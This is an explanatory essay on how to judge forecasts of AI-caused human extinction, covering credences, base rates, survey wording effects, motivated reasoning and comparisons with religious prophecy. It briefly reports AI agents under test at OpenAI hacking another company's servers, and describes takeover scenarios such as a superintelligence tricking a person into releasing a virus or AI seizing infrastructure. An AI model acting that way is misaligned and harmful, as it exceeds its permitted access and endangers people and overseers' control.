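# Judging forecasts of unlikely catastrophes: motivated reasoning and standards of evidence

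## Why forecasts of catastrophe are hard to judge

A forecast of catastrophe is a claim about the chance that some event will kill much or all of humanity. Astronomers make such forecasts about asteroids, physicists have made them about particle colliders, and biologists make them about engineered pandemics. The most disputed forecasts now concern artificial intelligence. Many of them are about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A catastrophe that humanity could recover from, even a very deadly one, is not existential in this sense.

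On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The next day his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, publicly agreed with him. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI smarter than the most capable people. He added, according to the Hindustan Times in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, that he thought the risk from current models was low and was worried about a superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better AI systems. The Financial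 Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'* that the figure was his personal view and not an official Anthropic estimate.

A 2022 forecasting tournament produced a much lower figure. Its median superforecaster (a person selected for an excellent record on short-range questions) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The Irish Times repeated that number in its coverage of the September warnings.

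The two forecasts cover different periods and were made four years apart. An extinction before 2036 is also an extinction before 2100, so a forecaster who gives 0.38% for the longer period can hardly give more than that for Hubinger's decade. This makes the disagreement wider than it looks. The gap in time may narrow it, because the superforecasters answered first and might answer differently after the progress that alarmed Hubinger. The Irish Times misreported Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which is roughly Coxon's date.

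Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior staff at the company tended to be more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The economist and columnist Tim Harford was unsure why this post drew such a strong reaction, since AI researchers had said similar things for years. He suggested that the reason might be its timing, soon after AI agents being tested at OpenAI had hacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face, or perhaps its cheerful exclamation mark.

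### How people ordinarily check a probability

Hubinger's 10% is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who sees a grey sky and thinks rain is 70% likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Anyone can have a credence in anything, with or without data, so a listener needs a way to tell good credences from bad ones.

Forecasts usually start from a *base rate*, how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) use the example of car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. To estimate how likely a driver is to have an accident, an insurer looks at past accidents among drivers in the same city, then refines the estimate with the driver's age and type of car.

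New evidence moves a credence up or down from there, and the *likelihood ratio* measures how far. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Take a smoke alarm that sounds on 90% of evenings when the kitchen is on fire and on 1% of evenings when it is not, usually because of toast. The likelihood ratio is 90. The rule for using it is

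odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

If the kitchen catches fire on one evening in 10,000, the odds of a fire before the alarm are 1 to 9,999. After it they are 90 to 9,999, or a probability of a little under 1%. The alarm is good evidence and a fire is still improbable, because fires were so rare to begin with. (It is also sensible to go and look.)

The same rule gives a rough size for the disagreement about AI. A credence of 0.38% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 262, and a credence of 10% to odds of 1 to 9, so a person who began at the lower figure would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 29 to reach the higher one. This is only an illustration, because it treats the two figures as if they covered the same period. Evidence of that strength is common in ordinary life, and the smoke alarm provides even stronger evidence.

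*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. One wet day after a 30% forecast is almost no evidence about her skill, so establishing calibration takes a long record of forecasts.

### Why these checks fail for extinction

Each of these tools assumes something that a forecast of human extinction lacks. The base rate needs similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum that starts with coin tosses, where past experience is a highly reliable guide. Car accidents come next, followed by political events such as a country's exit from the euro, where the analyst has to choose among several loose comparisons. They place extinction by AI beyond all of these. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal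 species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of those cases helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Asteroid impact is an exception among the great dangers because it involves a purely physical system, so scientists can combine past observations with a model they trust.

Jake Gold, a software engineer, argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that a stated probability implies expertise. He wrote that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate, yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *Están jugando con nuestras vidas*, called the 10% meaningless because it could as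 easily be 90% or 0%. That goes too far. The lack of a record counts against every estimate, including 0.38% and the zero that many people assume without stating it. If there were no reason to prefer one estimate to another, nobody would have grounds for reassurance either.

Calibration fails as a test of extinction forecasts because they cannot be usefully scored. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague experts was to make them state a measurable forecast, set a deadline and wait. Harford remarked that this is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Nobody would be left to score the forecast if it came true, and survival reveals almost nothing about its accuracy. Suppose that people are still alive in 2036. Anyone who believed Hubinger's figure at its minimum of 10% gave that outcome a probability of 90%, and anyone who held to 0.38%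 or less gave it at least 99.6%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so ten years of survival would barely shift a fair-minded person from one view to the other. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher figure by at least 26 to 1.

Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by asking about smaller harms. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and score those forecasts. They would still have to assume that skill at forecasting small disasters carries over to large ones, which a record of small disasters cannot establish.

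It is usually sound to suspend judgement until the evidence arrives, but with forecasts of catastrophe the delay may be fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor think the existing estimates are far too unreliable for public policy, yet they accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. They add that governments still have to choose which dangers to address, and give little attention to some, such as an alien invasion. Anyone judging these forecasts therefore has to decide before there is proof, without accepting every alarming estimate.

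### What motivated reasoning is

When evidence cannot settle a question quickly, people start to say that others believe what they want to believe. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses and that they are "wishful", meaning that our desires influence our outlook. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks or weighs evidence.

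The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She counted any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning as a motive, and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that later psychologists mostly use the term only for cases where the directional goal dominates. That narrower meaning is the relevant one here.

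On Kunda's account, a directional goal affects what people remember and infer. For example, a student who wants to believe that she will do well at university searches her memory and recalls more of her successes than her failures. She may also construct a theory about why people with her character tend to succeed. She thinks she has reviewed the evidence fairly because she does not notice that she used only part of what she knows, or that she could have argued the opposite from the same memories if she had wanted to believe it. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this.

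In this account, people cannot believe whatever they like, though popular use of the term "motivated reasoning" tends to omit this. They reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that they think would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they can't, they often have to accept the conclusion they did not want. So a motivated belief may have some real evidence behind it, and finding a motive does not show how much.

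People can be motivated to believe that a danger is small as easily as that it is large. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that part of him had actively resisted thinking about the subject because he feared that belief would bring moral duties he would rather avoid. He wondered whether, if he came to think the danger high, he could look his small grandson in the face while doing little about it. He compares this with his decision, long ago, not to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that its readers become vegetarians. On the other side, a researcher who has spent a career on the dangers of AI has a stake in their being real. Hutmacher and colleagues report the view that motivated reasoning grows stronger as a belief becomes more central to a person's identity. They give the example of a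 coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy and starts looking for faults in the study, perhaps because being a coffee drinker is part of how he sees himself.

Motivated reasoning can look from outside like three other things, one of which is lying. A liar does not believe what he says, while a motivated reasoner does. Much of the suspicion about AI companies is suspicion of lying, or at least of calculated speech. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) lists the motives that critics attribute to the companies: to make the product sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to obtain regulation that shuts out smaller competitors. He answers that AI experts with no company ties are just as concerned, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Coxon's case also suggests sincerity, since he told Axios that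 he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the warnings are sincere, but they are much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because motivated reasoners are also sincere and may want things other than money.

People can make honest errors without wanting the false conclusion to be true. A traveller who misses a train because he read last year's timetable wanted to catch it. Honest error is easy to tell from motivated reasoning in that case, but researchers find it much harder. Kunda recalls that in the 1970s critics could reinterpret every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning as the ordinary effect of prior beliefs and expectations. Hutmacher and colleagues still list how to tell whether a measured bias comes from motive or from something else as an open question. Psychologists have tried to separate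 the two by experiment, with mixed success.

The last of the three is caution. A homeowner who buys fire insurance has weighed a small chance of a large loss against the premium. She doesn't believe her house will burn down, and her neighbours would be wrong to call her decision wishful or gloomy thinking. A person who wants AI companies to slow down may be reasoning the same way, while thinking catastrophe unlikely and having no particular desire to be right.

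### Truth, cause and action

The quarrel over Hubinger's post ran together three questions: whether the claim is true, why someone believes it, and what to do about it.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) mainly addressed whether forecasts of superintelligence are true. He argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that larger language models will not be nearly enough, and that many key technical innovations are still missing. If he is right, Hubinger's forecast loses its main support. But Newport also called the idea of self-improving machines a trope that Silicon Valley futurists have peddled since the 1960s, which describes where the belief came from but doesn't show that it is false.

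Evidence often bears on one question and hardly at all on another. As Xataka pointed out, Coxon's decision to give up his shares shows that he believes his warning, but not that the warning is correct. His sacrifice has a high likelihood ratio for the claim "Coxon is sincere" and a much lower one for "AI will probably kill us". The second ratio is perhaps a little above 1, since an insider is somewhat more likely to become alarmed if the danger is real. A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to rely on his word, and less when he has set out an argument they can examine.

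Some objections were about the effects of making such forecasts. Gold endorsed another engineer's complaint that technologists who spread fear are irresponsible. Véliz argued that panic over these forecasts increases risk, because frightened people may hand power to whoever promises safety. Both may be right, but neither objection is a reason to think extinction is less likely.

Whether to act on a forecast is also a separate question from whether to believe it, and polls taken that month suggest that the public treats the two separately. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, while 48% wanted a pause in development and 31% wanted it to continue. Only 37% called the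 risk significant or worse, so at least one respondent in ten must have favoured a pause while rating the danger as moderate or lower, or while having no view of it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, reporting on the poll, saw no contradiction, since a person unsure of the probability can still want safety controls in place first. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found Americans inclined to slow AI development but not to stop it.

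A writer can address more than one of the questions without confusing them. When the psychologist Steven Pinker published his reasons for doubting the danger, Alexander replied with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He answered Pinker's four arguments first and then, as he had announced, impugned Pinker's honour, so a reader can accept his answers while ignoring the insults. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the political site Talking Points Memo ridiculed the habit of putting numbers on extinction but warned its mostly left-leaning readers against dismissing the whole matter as a scare. It quoted Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, who thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but still found his account of the companies plausible and disconcerting.

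The following sections follow the order a careful judge would work in. The judge first has to state the claim exactly, before assigning it a probability. The next sections cover the likeness to religious prophecy, the record of earlier warnings and the motives of both sides, because people offer all of these as reasons for not examining the argument. The rest cover the argument itself, the forecasters' records, the standard of evidence that the stakes require, and the decision about what to do.

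## Stating the claim and asking for a probability

After Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10%, other AI researchers offered higher ones, two of which appear in a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, with no deadline in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures are not enough to rank the three men by how alarmed they are. Irving's 50% could be spread over several centuries, which might leave less than 10% for the next decade. Williams may think regulation very likely, in which case his overall figure could be lower than Hubinger's.

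Before anyone can judge a forecast of an unlikely catastrophe, the forecaster has to specify the outcome, cause, deadline, and whether people act to prevent the disaster.

### Outcome and cause

Some forecasters mean extinction literally. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes everyone on the planet dying, down to "the last human drawing the last breath". Others mean a *global catastrophe*, an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people today. Some surveys use a much lower threshold. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that 272 experts gave a 21.5% probability to catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused mass casualties or more than $100 billion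 in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large.

Extinction is also a global catastrophe, so nobody can consistently think it more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. Loss of control over AI does not fit on the same scale, because people could lose control of AI systems without anyone dying, and a terrorist could kill millions using an AI system that did exactly as he asked. Words such as "permanent" are also a problem, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a society's failure to recover within some finite period does not establish that it never will. A forecaster who wants to include permanent losses therefore needs an observable substitute, such as a failure to recover within ten years.

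The terrorist example also shows why the cause matters. One forecaster might count his attack as a disaster caused by AI, another might count it as an engineered pandemic, and a third might count it as both and then add the two risks together. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a superintelligence might trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Most people would call that a disaster caused by AI, even though a person released the virus. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in the same article that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. A forecaster may reasonably be unsure how a disaster would happen, but still has to say which causes the forecast covers.

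### The deadline

A probability without a period means very little. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of disaster over *n* years is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

where *r* is the risk in a single year. The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year, and humanity has to get through all *n* of them. With a yearly risk of 0.105%, the chance of getting through one year is 99.895%, and the chance of getting through a hundred years in a row is about 90%. So a danger that looks negligible in any one year amounts to 10% over a century.

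The same formula puts forecasts with different deadlines on a common footing. The century forecast in this table is only an illustration.

| Forecast | Risk per year | Risk per decade | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% from 2022 to 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 10% over a century | 0.105% | 1.05% | 10% |
| 10% over a decade (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |
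| 70% over three years (Marcus Williams) | 33% | 98% | almost 100% |

Treating the superforecasters' 0.38% and Hubinger's 10% as forecasts for the same period gives a likelihood ratio of about 29 between them. Spreading the 0.38% evenly over its 78 years puts 0.05% in each decade and raises the ratio to about 230.

Assuming a constant yearly risk makes much more sense for asteroids than for AI. If the superintelligence Hubinger fears arrived and humanity got through the first few years unharmed, he might well think the later years much safer, so we can't attribute the 65% in the table to him.

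Journalists often misstate a forecast's deadline. The opening summary of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", although the article itself has the right phrase. The change shortens the forecast period from ten years to about four and raises the implied yearly risk from 1.05% to about 2.6%.

### Whether anyone tries to prevent it

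Williams's 70% is a *conditional* probability, one that applies only if something else is true. Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a conditional claim for its title, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build it. To get from a conditional forecast to an overall one, a forecaster needs two more numbers, the chance that the condition holds and the risk if it doesn't:

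P(disaster) = P(disaster | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(disaster | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose two people agree that the risk is 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one. The first thinks a slowdown is 90% likely, so her overall estimate of the risk is 16%. The second thinks it is 10% likely, so his is 64%. They disagree only about politics, but anyone who saw just the two totals would probably take them for an optimist and a pessimist about AI.

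This can also mislead readers of low forecasts. In a comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, an essay on the spread of expert opinion, one reader remarked that some optimistic forecasters must be assuming that governments will ban or curb AI. Citing those forecasts as a reason not to regulate AI would be a mistake.

Conditional questions can also be easier to study. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes replacing the probability that AI causes extinction with narrower ones, such as the probability that someone detects a specified dangerous behaviour in time, or that essential services recover from a specified disruption. Researchers can test these under controlled conditions. To get from these probabilities to a probability of extinction, somebody must also estimate how often the dangerous behaviour will occur and judge whether the list of dangers is complete.

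### Percentages against odds

Even when the claim is fixed, the probability people give can depend on how they are asked. Evidence for this comes from a public survey that accompanied the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists tried to persuade each other (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates. These graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to a later post by the institute and Bridget Williams.

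When the institute asked for a percentage, the graduates' median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a fair coin lands on tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The graduates then filled in the X in "1-in-X". Their median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

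The first median, 5%, was 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million (0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000). For AI, the ratio was 600,000.

The institute changed at least three things between the two surveys, and any of them could have lowered the answers. First, it switched from percentages to "1 in X". People see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where most figures lie between 5% and 95%, but they see "1 in X" in connection with lotteries and lightning. Second, it added examples. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. This may have happened here, since 1 in 15 million is close to the odds for the newborn president. Third, the graduates were answering for the second time, so they may have thought harder, or guessed that researchers who ask again with a list of rare events expect a smaller number.

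Because all of these changed together, the results don't show how much each contributed. An experiment could separate them by randomly dividing people into four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, and showing the examples to one group of each kind. If the examples caused most of the change, the groups that saw them would give lower answers in both formats.

Another study provides some evidence that format alone affects answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared an open-ended question with a visual scale from 0% to 100%. People using the scale gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, and the difference was greatest among those least comfortable with numbers. But this is a modest change in how people round, much smaller than a factor of 750,000.

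Katja Grace, who leads a well-known series of surveys of AI researchers, doubts that the experiment undermines them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. This is a good objection to the idea that people have a tiny probability in mind but express it badly. However, the graduates did give 5% and then 1 in 15 million. The most likely explanation is that most of them had no settled probability to report and gave one that seemed reasonable beside the numbers in front of them. In that case the lower answer is no more trustworthy than the higher one. AI's share of the total risk they estimated changed much less, from roughly 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second, if one simply divides the medians.

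Superforecasters and AI researchers have more practice with probabilities, and many had views on extinction before anyone asked them, so the effect on them is probably smaller. Even a much smaller effect could matter. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of only a thousand, it would become about 1 in 260,000. A forum discussion, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, describes the institute's plans to measure how reliably forecasters handle small probabilities and to find ways of asking that reduce their errors. The institute does not appear to have published a repeat of the experiment with either group, and Grace knew of only one observation of the effect.

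### The surveys of AI researchers

The figures journalists quote most often for expert opinion come from Grace's group, AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical from one survey to the next. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

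AI Impacts randomly assigned these people one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause it, and their median answer was 5%. The second group gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause it, and their median was 10%. The third group answered the first group's question for the next 100 years only, and their median was 5%. Everyone also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%.

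AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the first version was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less and three quarters gave 25% or less. Portfolio's figures are consistent with the last two, but only Hanania reports the first. The researchers clearly disagree with one another, which a headline giving only the median does not show.

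Hubinger's 10% is a much stronger claim than the researchers' 10%, so their figure doesn't support his. Two of the three versions of the survey question have no deadline, and the third has a longer one than his. All three also include disempowerment, so a researcher who expects machines to run the world while people go on living could answer 50% and put extinction near zero. Grace says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and there is some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote in about other kinds of disaster.

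Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of these questions, and the wording surely has some influence on what people think about. Portfolio mentions a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

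### Who answers

Nine out of ten researchers did not respond to the 2024 invitation. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are in general. Paul Christiano estimated how large this effect could be in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, using the roughly 40% of respondents in 2023 who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Suppose that such people are three times as likely to reply as everyone else. If 180 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and 30% of them reply compared with 10% of the rest, then 54 worried researchers and 82 others reply. The worried make up 40% of the replies but only 18% of the researchers, which Christiano rounded to 20%. Under the same assumption, the 51% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance in 2024 would represent only about 26% of all researchers, so the true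 median would be below 10%.

Grace argues that the real distortion was much smaller in 2023. The invitation did not mention risk, AI Impacts paid respondents, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", and who were therefore very unlikely to have been drawn to the survey by concern about extinction, gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. A small group of activists is thus unlikely to have produced the result, but many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question.

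Other kinds of selection may bias the results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The 2024 sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. If senior staff there are more worried than most, as Samuel Marks said of Anthropic, underrepresenting them lowers the result.

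An openly self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but the organisers also added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded, offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank to fill in, and asked more than two years later.

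### Finding the errors and repairing a claim

The wording of a question affects experts' forecasts too, and can lead to contradictions. Disaster through loss of control is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause disaster, so it cannot be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general, yet in 2023 it had the higher median. The added detail may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The timing questions produced a much larger contradiction. In the 2024 survey, the researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same chance on the automation of every occupation by 2098. The definitions differ a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 56 years.

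Because respondents round, many answers fall at 5% and 10% with few in between, so a small shift in opinion can move the median a lot. Between 2023 and 2024, the median for the first version doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2024, 51% of respondents answered 10% or above, so a shift of two or three people in a hundred could have brought the median back down. Rounding also hides the smallest estimates. Grace accepts that many of the people who entered 0% or 1% may have meant a tiny fraction of a percent.

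An error can also enter after the answers are collected, and readers can then catch it only by checking the original question. In a later survey of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average prediction was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after a reader complained, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different because a forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel will say progress was rapid and still think rapid progress very unlikely.

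Vague words avoid all these errors because they give nobody anything to check. Economists faced this problem with surveys that asked people whether they thought something "likely", and Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, reviews the work of those who began asking for probabilities instead. Christiano's statement of September 2026 could do with the same treatment. As reported by Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A version that others could judge might read:

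> If no government or company adopts limits on AI development beyond those in force on 7 October 2026, there is a probability *p* that AI systems will take control of major infrastructure before 1 January 2030 against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and that those people will try for six months to regain control and fail. If that happens, there is a probability *q* that at least a tenth of humanity will die as a result before 2035.

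The six months replace "irreversible", which nobody could confirm by any date, and the second sentence separates losing control from dying as a result. Christiano might choose other dates or thresholds, and only he can supply *p* and *q*. If he said 5% and 40%, the chance of both would be 2%, still assuming no new limits. He should then also write that as 1 in 50 and check whether he still believes it.

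## Deciding what a resemblance to religious prophecy shows

Once a forecaster has specified the outcome, the cause and the deadline, other people can examine the claim. Some critics of AI forecasts see no need to do so, because they think they recognise religious prophecy. In *The Doom Franchise*, a blog post of 17 November, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) describes some of his neighbours in the San Francisco Bay Area as a "millenarian death cult" that warns of a machine god. *Millenarian* movements expect a sudden and total transformation of the world, usually through a catastrophe. Their beliefs are a form of *eschatology*, religious teaching about the end of the world and what follows it.

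Nobody asks a hydrologist to assess a flood warning that a medium attributes to spirits. Before dismissing AI forecasts without expert assessment because they resemble prophecy, a judge needs to know which features the two share and whether those features had anything to do with the prophecies being false.

### The points of likeness

Robert Geraci made this comparison before the present dispute, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He found three main elements in early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books on robotics and AI by writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to a life beyond the body and presented it with the authority of science. They relied on evolution instead of God to guarantee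 the outcome.

Geraci was describing people who promise a paradise. Critics have since applied the comparison to people who fear that AI will kill everyone. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) describes a six-stage story that underlies most millenarian beliefs: people live in a fallen world, a prophet warns them, trials follow, humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power steps in, and paradise begins. In Thelot's AI version, the frail human body is the fallen world and mass unemployment is the trial. A superintelligence that does not share human values then threatens everyone, until AI researchers rescue humanity by giving it the right values.

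This table sets five features that recur in such comparisons beside the two kinds of AI forecast.

| Feature | Christian apocalypse | Forecast of AI disaster | Promise of AI paradise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent break in history | Christ returns and ordinary history stops | Superintelligence arrives within years or decades | A "singularity" opens a new age |
| Superhuman agent | God, opposed by the Antichrist | A superintelligence that nobody controls | A superintelligence that serves people or merges with them |
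| Destruction or paradise | Tribulation and judgement, then a new heaven and earth | Extinction, unless people prevent it | Abundance and very long life |
| A few who know | The prophet and the faithful | Researchers who study the danger | Founders and engineers |
| A duty to prepare | Repent and spread the word | Slow down and work on safety | Build faster and remove obstacles |

Prominent people have made the claims in the last column. The Social Science Research Council's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff". It also cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who announced the dawn of an "intelligence age", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicts its culmination. Hubinger also works at Anthropic, so both kinds of forecast have come from people at the same company. Kurzweil expects people to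 merge with superintelligent machines and expand their intelligence millions of times over. The theologian William Grassie, quoted by CTNS, a centre for theology and the natural sciences, calls the movement around this idea "a kind of secular religion".

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, published in the magazine Noema on 27 February 2024, the historian Thomas Moynihan finds much older parallels for both sides. He compares *accelerationists*, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, with the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit, who thought they could become divine by throwing off every moral restraint. He compares people who worry about AI safety with late-medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who argued that God's power could have no limits and then found the idea frightening. These theologians distinguished the orderly way God has acted from everything God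 could do. Moynihan likens this to the modern distinction between an AI system that shares human values and one that might do anything.

These parallels are real, but critics create some of the match by combining beliefs that different people hold. Thelot's fallen world and paradise come mainly from the optimists, while the threat of destruction comes from people who fear AI, and few individuals believe the whole story. The stages are also broad enough to fit non-religious events. Thelot's own examples include an approaching asteroid and scientists who work out how to divert it at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the course of a small one to show that it could be done. Because the template fits real dangers as well as it fits the Book of Revelation, a forecast that matches it could be either a religious prophecy or a description of a real danger.

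### Where the comparison breaks down

Geraci's three elements hardly apply to a forecast like Hubinger's. Someone who sees a 10% chance that everyone will die within ten years isn't longing for that outcome, and it doesn't involve anyone receiving a purified body.

Moynihan distinguishes apocalypse from extinction more generally. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by punishing the wicked, rewarding the faithful and showing that all the suffering had a point, whereas extinction ends that order, at least if humans are the only beings who have one. The universe carries on with nobody left to care how things turned out. He therefore regards human extinction as a modern idea, which could arise only once people thought of nature as indifferent to them.

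The duty to prepare also differs. Christians who await the Last Judgement can prepare for it, but they do not hope to prevent it. Thelot writes that both stories treat the cataclysm as "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise to arrive. That may describe some accelerationists, but not people who warn of extinction, because they want to prevent it and many think they can.

Defenders of AI forecasts usually add that forecasters, unlike prophets, describe a mechanism others can inspect, give probabilities, and revise their dates. All three practices count for something, but prophets have sometimes done much the same.

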